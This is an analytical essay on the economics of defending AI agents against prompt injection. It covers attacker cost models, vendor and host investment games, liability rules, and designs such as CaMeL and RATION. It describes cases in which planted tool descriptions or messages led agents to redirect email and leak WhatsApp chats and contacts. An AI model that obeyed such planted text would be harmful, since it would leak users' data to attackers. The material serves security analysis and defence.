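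In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley distinguishes scalable attacks from non-scalable ones. Doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack but doubles the cost of a non-scalable one. Herley classes messages that draw on research about the recipient as non-scalable. Attackers could not give every user such individual attention, because even two million attackers facing two billion users would have 1,000 users each.

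Targeted attacks reach far fewer people than spam. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), a set of slides about an earlier paper by Herley, compares the two using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. At the minimum wage, $2,800 would pay for 386 targeted attacks that take an hour each. Each attack would have to earn about $7.25 on average, while each spam email earned less than a thousandth of a cent.

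A targeted attacker therefore needs victims whose value is unusually high and visible from outside. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* notes that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, because a small group owns so much of it. Attacking the rest would lower the attacker's return. So a company's finance director may face an attacker who tries every path, while most users face only mass attacks.

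Even when some people are profitable to attack, finding them is difficult. Let *d* be the share of people who are profitable to attack, and *T* the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. Herley shows that the clues an attacker uses to select victims must be at least *T*/*d* times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is profitable to attack and one attack in 20 must succeed, that ratio is 500. By comparison, mammograms, after decades of development, flag women with breast cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women without it.

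Thieves also have to turn stolen access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices who receive the money and send it on irreversibly. Each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Herley argues that the supply of these accomplices, rather than of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft.

### Cheap personalised attacks

Herley's distinction depends on the cost of researching and writing to each victim, which AI could reduce considerably. Suppose the cost of a targeted attack falls from $7.25 to about seven cents, with the same chance of success and the same gain. The attacker would then need one success in 2,000 attacks to break even instead of one in 20. With one profitable victim in 10,000, the clues used to choose victims would have to be only five times as common among profitable victims as among other people, which is less selective than a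 mammogram. More people would also become worth attacking. This calculation assumes the fall in cost and is not evidence that criminals have achieved it.

Prompt injection can reduce the attacker's costs further because the victim's own assistant does the research. In the guesthouse example, the attacker wrote a single paragraph for all visitors, which made the attack as cheap to spread as spam. Each visitor's assistant then searched the mailbox for that visitor's tax return, so the attack took something different from each victim.

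Cheap personalisation therefore weakens the distinction, because ordinary users could start to receive attacks once reserved for valuable targets. But attackers still have to profit on average. If research and writing become almost free but stolen money still has to pass through accomplices, thefts may rise much less than attacks.

Personalised attacks might also be harder to notice. Herley points out that a mass attack alerts defenders because it reaches many people. If AI wrote a different text for each victim, a single host might see only one example and be unable to connect it with the others.

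### Private defence and shared detection

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that companies spend too much on their own defences and too little on pooling what they detect. The paper concerns cyber defence in general. It models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI, across several "attack surfaces", which correspond roughly to an agent's paths. The probability of a breach on one surface is

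*q* = *q*₀*h* / [*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ*ds*)].

Here *q*₀ is the probability when neither side uses AI, *d* is the defender's investment, and *s* is the defender's capacity to process warning signs. The attacker's investment raises *h*, the strength of the attack, and lowers δ, the effectiveness of the defence.

Suppose *q*₀ is 20%. If the defender's investment raises δ*ds* to 3 and the attacker doesn't respond, the probability of a breach falls to 6%. If the attacker then doubles *h*, it rises to 11%. If the attacker also finds ways around the defence, reducing δ*ds* to 1, the probability returns to 20%. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. The more the defender has invested, the more an attacker gains from eroding the defence.

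The central result compares how much one more unit of investment helps each side. When neither side has yet invested and the defender's capacity to process signals is divided equally among *N* surfaces, the attacker's effect relative to the defender's is

*R*₀ = α*N* / [δ₀*s*(1 + γ(*N* − 1))],

where α measures how quickly investment strengthens attacks and δ₀ is the defence's initial effectiveness. The remaining term, γ, measures how much a warning on one surface helps on the others, from zero to one.

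Suppose *R*₀ is 0.5 with one surface, so a unit of defence has twice the effect of a unit of attack. With ten surfaces and no sharing of warnings, *R*₀ rises to 5, and the attacker has the advantage. If warnings are half as useful on other surfaces as on the one where they arose, *R*₀ is 0.91, and if they are equally useful on all surfaces, it returns to 0.5.

In this last case, every additional surface still adds to the risk because it gives the attacker another chance. Bono's description of the attacker's advantage from having more surfaces as "completely neutralized" is true of *R*₀ but not of the risk.

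Bono's conclusions about companies go beyond the equations, as the paper acknowledges.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| With fully shared warnings, *R*₀ does not rise with the number of surfaces | Derived from the model of one defender |
| Good sharing of warnings makes attackers switch to simpler attacks | Derived in an extension, with added assumptions about when complex attacks pay |
| Companies overspend on private defence | Argued from earlier work on attackers who choose among victims |
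| Companies underspend on shared detection | Argued by analogy with other public goods |

The argument that companies overspend is the same as in the two-host example. Each company's defence redirects attacks to others, so its private return is higher than its social return. Grossklags and colleagues derived a similar result in the weakest-target game, which gives this part of Bono's argument some independent support. But the argument applies only where attackers choose among victims. Against the mass attacker that Florêncio and Herley describe, private defence helps other users, and companies may well spend too little on it.

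The argument that companies underspend concerns patterns that no company can see alone, such as a series of related attacks on many companies. A host that reports a new injection text bears the cost of reporting it, while most of the benefit goes to others. The argument is plausible, but Bono doesn't model several companies deciding whether to share, or include the cost of making warnings useful on other surfaces.

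In the two-host example, the hosts spent $40,000 a month on separate classifiers and ended up worse off. Spending the same amount on a shared service would leave them better off than at the start, as long as it cut the attack success rate on both assistants below 6%. Shared detection also leaves attackers with fewer weak hosts to move to, although some might change their methods instead. Bono expects an attacker with a lot to gain, such as a state, to switch to simpler attacks on the same target.

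### Injection attacks in the field

The injections researchers have found on the public web are mostly crude, and few aim at theft. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Software first looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified each passage as a planted instruction or ordinary discussion of prompt injection, and people checked the results.

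Many of the instructions were pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, or requests that AI systems stay away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced theft techniques that researchers published in 2025. Still, detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as AI lowers their cost.

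*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators themselves had placed about 81% of these injections, often in technical headers that visitors never see.

Cases from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. The researchers put some of them in more than one category. The largest groups were 8,894 attempts to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense, and 4,093 attempts to protect personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 were attempts to extract information, nine by asking for the system prompt and four by asking for other secrets.

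Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the planted instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These searches probably missed the most capable attackers. Both relied on known phrases, and a persuasive email about a company restructuring might contain none of them. Common Crawl also excludes private mailboxes and most social media. Other security companies have reported live attacks. Palo Alto Networks did so in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a Forcepoint study alongside Google's.

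Neither search of the web tested for displacement. The 32% rise could come from new attackers, from criminals who had abandoned other methods, or from more website owners running experiments. The contest with 464 participants showed that attacks developed against robust models often work on weaker ones too. Attackers could therefore move between products, but the contest did not show that they do.

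The British banks could see fraud shift because they counted losses separately for shops, cash machines and online purchases. A host could look for a similar shift by comparing the number of attempts on each path before and after it protects one of them. It would also need other companies' records to find out whether attackers had moved to those companies.

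## Many tool vendors with unequal investment

An agent may use tools from a dozen vendors, and an attacker needs only one that brings planted text into the model's context. The host can reduce the risk from every tool, for instance by choosing a more resistant model, while each vendor can protect only its own. How much each party spends depends on what it would lose in an attack, and the vendor of a free tool may lose very little.

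### How agents acquire tools

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A vendor writes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a host application uses a server. The host's software connects to the server, asks for a list of tools, and makes the list available to the model. It then passes the model's tool calls to the server and the server's replies back to the model. The vendor's text therefore enters the model's context as a description before any work begins and as a reply after each call.

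Some servers run on the user's computer and others on the vendor's. Users find them in a public registry and in marketplaces, and some directories also offer skills, which are packages of written instructions for an agent. Security labels on these listings can mean different things. Smithery's *WhatsApp Personal Account Connector* (2025), a marketplace page for a tool that reads and sends WhatsApp messages, shows a "secure" label from the security company Invariant Labs. Snyk's *whatsapp-mcp* (2026) rates a similar skill as medium risk because other people's messages could carry planted instructions. A user who saw only the "secure" label would not learn that anyone who can message her can also send text to her agent.

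When an attacker abuses a tool, the user usually suffers first. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) points out that a server's code runs with the user's credentials and access to files. The host may also have to pay refunds or lose customers. But a vendor who gives a tool away has no sales to lose, and often little reputation. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub.

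### A rogue tool that redirected a trusted one

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers connected the coding agent Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to their own server, which had a tool for adding two numbers. They hid a passage in the adding tool's description, where the model would read it but the user normally would not. According to the passage, the email tool had to send every message to a certain address to avoid a technical problem, and the agent should not bother the user with this detail. When the user asked for an email to someone else, the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead.

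Nobody had tampered with the email tool. The email would have been misdirected even if the tool's vendor had written flawless code, because the planted text came from another vendor. The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so a user who connects one carelessly built or malicious server puts the others at risk too.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) followed six days later with a rogue server that offered a fact of the day and had a harmless description when the user approved it. On its second launch, the server substituted a description with instructions to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number, with the user's chat history attached. The attack needed only this description, so it worked without the agent calling the rogue tool, and running the rogue server in isolation would not have helped. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but only "Hi" was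 visible, and the stolen chats were out of sight to the right.

Two days later, the researchers added a version of the attack with no rogue server, in which an ordinary WhatsApp message made the agent leak the user's contacts. They found this attack slightly harder and suggested that models may give less authority to a tool's replies than to its description. If so, vendors have more power over an agent than strangers who send it text.

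Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full descriptions, controlling the flow of data between servers, and pinning descriptions. With pinning, the host records a fingerprint of each approved description and refuses a changed one. The company, which sells agent security software, published no success rates. Its experiments show that such attacks were possible with early 2025 models, but not how often they would work today.

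### Weaknesses and upkeep across the ecosystem

Several surveys have since measured how well vendors maintain their servers. Guo and colleagues collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces in 2025 and found that more than half were invalid or of little value, such as placeholders and abandoned copies. Vendors had updated 41% of the 8,060 valid servers within the previous 90 days and left 22% untouched for over a year.

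In August 2026, the official registry listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan ran a pattern-matching scanner on the code of 14,353 of them. The scanner flagged a serious weakness in 11.1%. Kraishan then checked 294 of the findings by hand, judged only 56% to be real, and corrected the estimate to about 7.6%. If 7.6% of servers had a serious weakness and a user picked ten at random, the chance of at least one weak server would be 55%. Users do not pick at random, and an attacker may be unable to reach some of the weaknesses, so the figure only illustrates how quickly the risk grows with the number of servers.

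Most of the serious weaknesses were ordinary. About 6.8% of servers, after correction, accepted network connections too freely, for instance because the vendor had switched off authentication. The scanner found no hidden instructions of the kind Invariant Labs had planted, although it could have missed disguised ones.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 live servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Almost 92% of the servers did not use OAuth, a common standard for granting access. Those servers were not necessarily unprotected, since some may have used another method or served only public data. Of the 640 servers Padilla had confirmed in all, 41.6% disappeared within three days.

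Vendors also differ in how they respond to reports. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, studied 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Vendors treated 33 of them as a high priority, acknowledged nine without fixing them, and ignored three. Repairs took an average of 37 days, and the unrepaired vulnerabilities had been public for an average of 92. Of the 41 repairs the team examined, four left the server exploitable.

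Even a large company may stop maintaining a tool, as Anthropic did with its server for the messaging service Slack. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes how an attacker could use the server to leak data. The agent posts a link that contains the data, and Slack sends the data to the attacker when it fetches the page for a preview.

A server's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. Kraishan divided the servers into ten groups by number of stars. Serious findings were rarest in the most popular group, at 7.5%, and most common in the second-least popular, at 18.6%, with no steady trend between them. Larger programs had more findings, and popular servers tend to be larger.

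A server can also change after the user has chosen it. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 41% had changed their summary, software package or network address while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes were probably just rewritten summaries, but 370 servers had moved to a different network host. The registry doesn't record the descriptions of individual tools, so it would not have shown the switch in the WhatsApp attack. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding, perhaps because careless vendors are responsible for both.

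### What the host and the vendors choose to spend

Let *s* be the effort of the host's shared defence and *x*ⱼ that of vendor *j*'s own. As before, if the defences fail independently, the total effort against an attacker who picks the weakest tool is

*F* = *s* + min(*x*ⱼ),

and the attack fails with probability *P* = 1 − e^(−*F*).

Suppose there are ten vendors. Stopping the attack is worth $50,000 to the host and $4,000 to each vendor, and each unit of effort costs whoever supplies it $1,000. The host's ratio of benefit to cost is 50, so it wants a total effort of ln 50, or 3.91. Each vendor's ratio is 4, so each wants a total of only ln 4, or 1.39.

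The host therefore supplies all the effort, like the bank under total effort. In the only equilibrium, it supplies 3.91 units and 2% of attacks succeed.

One indifferent vendor is enough to produce this result. If nine of the vendors had a ratio of 200 and the tenth was a hobbyist with a ratio of 4, the hobbyist would still supply nothing, because the host's 3.91 units are more than enough for her. The other nine can't raise the minimum without her, so they would supply nothing either. This assumes that every vendor suffers from a successful attack, whichever tool it comes through. A vendor that suffers only from attacks through its own tool has a reason to be slightly safer than the weakest one, as in the weakest-target game.

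Having the host provide all the protection is efficient if its unit cost is lower than the vendors' combined unit cost. The host can add a unit of protection for $1,000, while raising the weakest tool's protection by one unit costs $10,000 because all ten vendors have to invest. The host still stops a little early because it ignores the vendors' losses. If it counted the full $90,000 at stake, it would choose the optimal 4.50 units, and attacks would succeed 1.1% of the time. But the combined payoff in equilibrium is only 0.25% below the maximum.

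The host can be the wrong party to do the work if there are few vendors and they can protect their tools cheaply. Suppose two vendors can each add a unit for $200 by removing hidden text at the source, and each still has a ratio of 4. Their combined unit cost is $400, so they should do all the work and supply 4.86 units each. In equilibrium, the host supplies its 3.91 units anyway, and the combined payoff is about 5% below the maximum. With six such vendors, the combined unit cost would be $1,200, and the host should do the work again.

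Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that a host can make up for weak tools. They built a system that adds warnings to the descriptions of vulnerable tools and makes the model reconsider each call, without changing the vendors' code. In tests with GPT-4o, the system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 57% to 0.04%. Without the reconsideration step, even warnings about the wrong kind of vulnerability cut it to 10%. The 792 attack prompts used known jailbreak strategies, so an attacker who studied the new descriptions might do better.

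The host's defence helps only if the attack goes through the host's system. If a server accepts connections from anyone, an attacker can contact it directly and bypass the model. *F* is then min(*x*ⱼ), and the vendors are in a pure weakest-link game. In the ten-vendor example, they would supply at most 1.39 units each, and a quarter of such attacks would succeed, however good the model was. The most common weakness in Kraishan's census allows this kind of direct attack.

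### When host and vendor defences miss the same attacks

Suppose the host and the vendors use similar classifiers that miss the same attacks, so that the total effort is only the larger of *s* and min(*x*ⱼ). When each chooses its own effort, the host still supplies 3.91 units and the vendors supply none.

Forcing the vendors to spend more can make everyone less safe. Once each vendor supplies more than about 2.32 units, the host does better to drop its own defence, because the money it saves is worth more to it than the extra protection. If a regulator required 2.5 units from each vendor, the vendors would spend $25,000, the host would supply nothing, and the attack success rate would rise from 2% to 8.2%.

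Relying on the host alone is also risky if attackers learn to beat its model. If a better attacker cut the host's effort to 0.10, as happened to Claude Opus 5 in the coding tests, about 90% of attacks would succeed through any of the tools. Independent vendor defences of 1.39 units would limit the success rate to 23%, but defences that miss the same attacks as the model would help little.

The problem grows when many hosts use one model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyze a large group of agents built on a shared model and find a common risk that adding more agents does not dilute. In their analysis, linked operators spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall is larger when one operator's failure can do more harm to the others. The numbers are illustrative, and the two US Federal Reserve System economists describe the paper as preliminary.

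### Admission rules and minimum standards

A host or marketplace can refuse tools below a minimum level of security. Suppose three vendors supply 3, 2 and 0.2 units of security because their other customers demand it. The host adds 3.71 units to reach its target. If it drops the weakest tool, it needs to add only 1.91 and saves $1,800, so it should drop the tool if the tool is worth less than that. If the host dropped the tool but still added 3.71 units, the attack success rate would fall from 2% to 0.3%.

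Admission rules also give vendors a private reason to invest. If a marketplace listing is worth $3,000 to a vendor, the vendor will supply up to three units to keep it. Although a vendor can free ride on the host's model, it must pass the admission test itself, even if other vendors have already passed.

A one-time test isn't enough, however, because servers change. Of the servers that changed, half first changed within a day of publication. Kraishan recommends that the registry record each version of a tool's definition, and that clients ask for the user's consent again when a server moves to a new network host. Pinning would let hosts enforce a similar rule themselves. It catches a changed description, but not a server that keeps its description and starts returning planted text in its replies.

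A minimum standard for all vendors can fail to make a system safer, even if the defences fail independently. In the ten-vendor example, a standard of one unit would cost the vendors $10,000, but the host would cut its own effort from 3.91 units to 2.91, so the success rate would stay at 2%. The standard would have to exceed 3.91 units to make this system safer.

The case for a standard is much stronger when attackers can bypass the host, because the host then can't offset the vendors' effort. Kraishan suggests safer defaults in the software that vendors build on, such as accepting connections only from the user's own computer and keeping authentication on unless the vendor deliberately disables it. These defaults require very little of vendors and address the most common serious weakness.

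### Liability

Varian worked out which legal rules would make selfish parties choose the socially optimal effort. Under total effort, the rule is to fine the party that can improve reliability most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's loss from a failure. If party 1 has the lowest cost, it then chooses its effort so that

(*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *c*₁,

which is also the condition for the social optimum. In the bank-and-shop example, a $4,000 fine on the bank for each failure raises its effort from 2.30 units to the optimal 2.64.

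The paper's formula for the fined party's payoff appears to contain a sign error. It adds *v*₂[1 − *P*], as if the party received the money when the system failed, but the condition above requires subtracting it. With the plus sign, a bank would receive $4,000 for each failure and would supply only 1.79 units.

In the ten-vendor example, the host can supply effort at the lowest cost. Fining the host $40,000 for each successful attack, an amount equal to the vendors' combined losses, would raise its effort to the optimal 4.50 units. The table compares this with the other outcomes. Costs and payoffs are in thousands of dollars, and the combined payoff leaves out the fine because someone else receives it.

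| Rule | Host's effort | Each vendor's effort | Attacks that succeed | Total spending | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.91 | 0 | 2.0% | 3.91 | 84.29 |
| Vendors must supply 1 unit; independent defences | 2.91 | 1 | 2.0% | 12.91 | 75.29 |
| Vendors must supply 2.5 units; independent defences | 1.41 | 2.5 | 2.0% | 26.41 | 61.79 |
| Vendors must supply 2.5 units; defences miss the same attacks | 0 | 2.5 | 8.2% | 25.00 | 57.61 |
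| $40,000 fine on the host | 4.50 | 0 | 1.1% | 4.50 | 84.50 |

Under weakest link, holding one party liable for every failure gives the other no reason to take care. If the shop had to compensate the bank in full, the bank would get its $10,000 whether or not the system worked, so it would neglect its own machine. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and a party pays for the other's loss only if it fell short.

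For the bank and the shop, due care is the optimal 1.95 units of effort. If the bank meets it, the shop gains from raising its effort to 1.95, because more effort reduces its expected loss and the damages it expects to pay. It stops there because further effort would not make the system more reliable. Varian adds that the legal standard gives the parties an obvious level to settle on among the many weakest-link equilibria.

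This rule suits attacks that bypass the host. With ten vendors and $90,000 at stake, due care would be 2.20 units of effort per vendor. The attacks' success rate would fall to 11%, compared with 25% in the best equilibrium without a rule. A court can't observe effort directly, so it would have to look for signs of care such as authentication and quick repairs.

Liability also requires someone who can pay. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) discusses Steven Shavell's earlier comparison of standards and liability, which depended on the chance that a firm goes bankrupt or its victims never sue. Both are likely with a hobbyist who published a free tool under a pseudonym, so a marketplace may be able to influence that vendor more easily than a court can.

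Lam shows that full liability can fail even when the vendor can pay. In Lam's model, a software company can invest in preventing attacks or in finding flaws after release, and some of its customers can protect themselves once they know about a flaw. A fully liable company pays for its customers' losses but not for their efforts to protect themselves. Repair after release therefore costs the company less than it costs society, so the company spends too little on prevention and too much on repair. A minimum standard combined with partial liability restores the social optimum.

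Lam's result differs from Varian's because each party in Varian's model makes only one kind of effort. Lam's model is closer to the case of a tool vendor who publishes a patch and leaves users to install it. But it treats attackers as a fixed risk, so it doesn't account for them moving to another vendor.

### A simulated 2% minimum

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) compares mandatory minimum spending with insurance by simulating ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The simulation has 5,000 defenders, 50 attackers and 200 insurers, with inputs based on published data where possible. At the start, the average defender stops 28% of attacks.

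In each round, a defender invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Each attacker then meets 100 randomly chosen defenders and attacks those that look profitable, if it can afford to. Security wears off unless defenders keep paying for it. Hastings and Sethumadhavan ran each version of the simulation 100 times.

| Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No rule | Defenders lose everything, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs |
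| Spend at least 1% of wealth on security each round | Defenders lose everything, mostly to security spending |
| Spend at least 2% | Attacks soon stop, and defenders keep part of their wealth |
| Compulsory insurance | Defenders lose everything, and insurers gain about 10% |
| Insurance sold without profit | Defenders buy more of it but still lose everything, and insurers lose about 10% |

With a 1% minimum, attackers survive on poorly protected companies until the others have spent all their wealth on defence. With a 2% minimum, the average defender stops more than 70% of attacks within about ten rounds, before the attackers are rich enough to continue. Insurance spreads the losses but gives attackers no reason to stop. Hastings and Sethumadhavan see this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game, because money taken from weak defenders finances attacks on strong ones.

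The 2% figure deserves little confidence. The simulation ends after 50 rounds without an attack, and a company that spends 2% of its remaining wealth each round has about 36% of its original wealth left after 50 rounds. Without any rule, defenders take roughly 500 rounds to lose half of their wealth, so after 50 rounds they would probably have more left than defenders under the 2% rule. The rule comes out ahead because the simulation ends soon after the attacks stop, which also ends the compulsory spending.

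The result also depends on the economy not growing. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let defenders' wealth grow by 1% or more per round, that growth outpaced the ransoms, even though average security fell to zero. They say the model is useful for showing how outcomes respond to changes in the inputs, not as a realistic picture of the world. Read that way, it shows that a minimum can be high enough to be expensive but too low to deter attackers. Ebel and Mitra reached a similar conclusion about partial defences with a different model.

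### What current guidance asks of each party

The Frontier Model Forum divided responsibility for agent security among five groups in its June 2026 brief.

| Party | What the brief asks or expects |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate how others will use the model, and keep working on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning |
| Deployers, including hosts | Isolate the agent, limit its permissions, check inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs |
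| Providers of tools and agent software | No specific duty in the list |
| Websites and services that agents visit | May be able to detect what an agent has authority to do |
| Users | Choose suitable tasks, and grant or withdraw permissions with the risks in mind |

This division is close to the equilibrium of the host-and-vendors game, in which the vendors contribute nothing. It makes sense for attacks that pass through the model, because the host can protect every tool at once, but it does little about servers that attackers can reach directly, which only the vendor can fix.

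Government guidance, such as the joint advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks, also places most of the work on the organisations that deploy the agents. The Forum cites a May 2026 US National Security Agency paper on MCP to support the point that the protocol alone can't guarantee security and that much depends on how carefully people implement it.

The Forum describes directories of vetted tools, to which users and companies can still add their own. It suggests testing any tool from outside the directory in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before giving it access to real data. The rogue server in the WhatsApp demonstration could have passed such a test, because it was harmless until its second launch.

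## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The defences described so far mostly lower the chance that an attacker takes control of an agent. A host can also limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, for instance by capping how much it can spend. Expected loss is the probability of a hijack times the damage it causes, so halving either one halves the expected loss if attackers don't change their behaviour. If the attacker gains what the victim loses, halving either one also halves the attacker's expected gain from each attempt.

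Attackers can often make up for a lower success rate by retrying or by finding more effective text, but no injected text can raise a spending cap that ordinary code enforces.

### A better classifier or a spending cap

Suppose a host runs an assistant that pays its users' bills, and attackers make 1,000 attempts a month to divert the payments to themselves. Each attempt costs them $5, including the accounts they lose, and 2% of attempts succeed, each taking $2,000 from one user. The host can buy a classifier that cuts the success rate to 0.5%, or it can stop the assistant from paying out more than $200 per user per month without the user's approval.

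| Defence | Success rate per attempt | Loss per success | Attacker's cost per success | Monthly loss from 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | $2,000 | $250 | $40,000 |
| Classifier | 0.5% | $2,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Cap | 2% | $200 | $250 | $4,000 |
| Both | 0.5% | $200 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the classifier, a successful attack costs the attacker $1,000 and brings in $2,000, so attacks continue. With the cap, it costs $250 but brings in only $200, so attackers do better to stop, and the loss falls to zero instead of $4,000.

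Now suppose attackers find a method that works 90% of the time, with or without the classifier. Each success then costs them less than $6, so attacking is profitable even with the cap. A thousand attempts would cost users $1.8 million without the cap and $180,000 with it. The cap no longer deters attackers as it did when the success rate was low, but it still prevents 90% of the loss after the other defences have failed.

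The cap has to cover the month's total, because an attacker could make ten payments under a limit of $200 per payment. It also adds work for users, who must approve any legitimate bill that would take the total above $200. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends placing such limits as close as possible to the effect they restrict, so a payment threshold belongs in the payment system. The guide uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible with all the controls in force.

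Hosts can easily cap how much money a hijacked agent loses, because money can be stolen in part, but a document such as a tax return usually leaks in full. They therefore protect data by restricting what an agent can read and where it can send information.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The guesthouse assistant had all three, since it could read the mailbox, read the page of reviews and send email.

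The theft needs the reviews to carry the attacker's instructions to the model, the mailbox to supply the tax return, and a means of sending the tax return out. Removing any one of these stops all thefts of this kind, however persuasive the planted text, which is why Willison prefers this to a filter that stops 99% of attacks. He considers the means of sending data out generally the easiest to remove.

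Removing an element of the trifecta means removing every instance of it. An assistant without an email tool might still leak data through an image address or a link, so blocking leaks is a weakest-link problem, as the expired domain showed. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that can't send anything to an attacker may still be able to delete its user's files.

### Meta's Rule of Two

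Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. It needs supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

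Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. They could remove B by running it without real mail, for instance in a test environment. They could remove C by letting it write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft.

An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might first browse the web without access to private data, then switch to internal systems with outside communication turned off. The switch has to be one-way, because text that an attacker planted on a web page may still be in the model's context.

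Meta published no measurements with the rule, and its effect depends on what each developer removes. An agent that satisfies the rule can still do harm. For example, a research agent with no private data could fill in web forms for an attacker. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle of giving a program only the access its task requires.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

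CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent keep all three elements of the trifecta but prevents untrusted text from choosing its actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split the agent between two models. One plans and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads the text and has no tools. The agent works in four steps:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program, written in what *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes as a restricted subset of Python.
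2. Ordinary code runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the reading model extracts it and returns it as a value.
4. The code labels each value with its origin and checks the labels against a set of rules before each tool call.

For the question about dogs, the program would fetch the guesthouse's page, have the reading model look for the answer, and show it to the user. The white paragraph might make that answer wrong, but the program has no step that opens the mailbox. In CaMeL, the sequence of steps, called the control flow, depends only on the user's request.

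The labels are necessary because an attacker can do harm without changing the steps. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send her booking details to the email address on the guesthouse's page, and the attacker's review contains a false address. The program would run as planned but send the details to the attacker. Because the address is labeled as coming from a web page, a rule can block the email or require the user's approval first.

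Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this second kind in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The planted text imitated information that the agent trusts, such as the sender's name on an email, and contained no instructions. On AgentDojo, 49.1% of these attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defence, compared with 0.2% of ordinary planted instructions.

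Separating the two models, without rules on data, cut the success rate of the new attacks to 25.0%. Adding the rules in CaMeL's normal mode reduced it only to 23.1%, because a programming error removed the labels from values that the reading model had extracted. A strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value decides whether a later step runs. It stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed 36.5% of its tasks when not under attack, compared with 86.5% without CaMeL.

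### Successors that check each action

A plan made in advance fails when the agent's next step depends on what it finds. Two designs published in autumn 2026 therefore let the agent plan as it goes and check each action before it takes effect.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits what an agent can do in each task. Before the work begins, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as the permitted recipient of an email, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three emails. The system also uses records of similar tasks to add a list of tools and typical amounts of activity. Ordinary code then checks every tool call and blocks any that break an explicit limit or use an unlisted tool. If the agent breaks neither rule but is more active than in 95% of earlier runs, the code pauses it and prompts it to reconsider.

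The team, mainly from the AI search company Perplexity, compared RATION with 13 other defences, including CaMeL. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: CaMeL | Attacks: RATION | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: CaMeL | Tasks: RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 83.6% |
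| ASB | 46.8% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| DTap | 38.7% | 28.4% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 68.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.3% |

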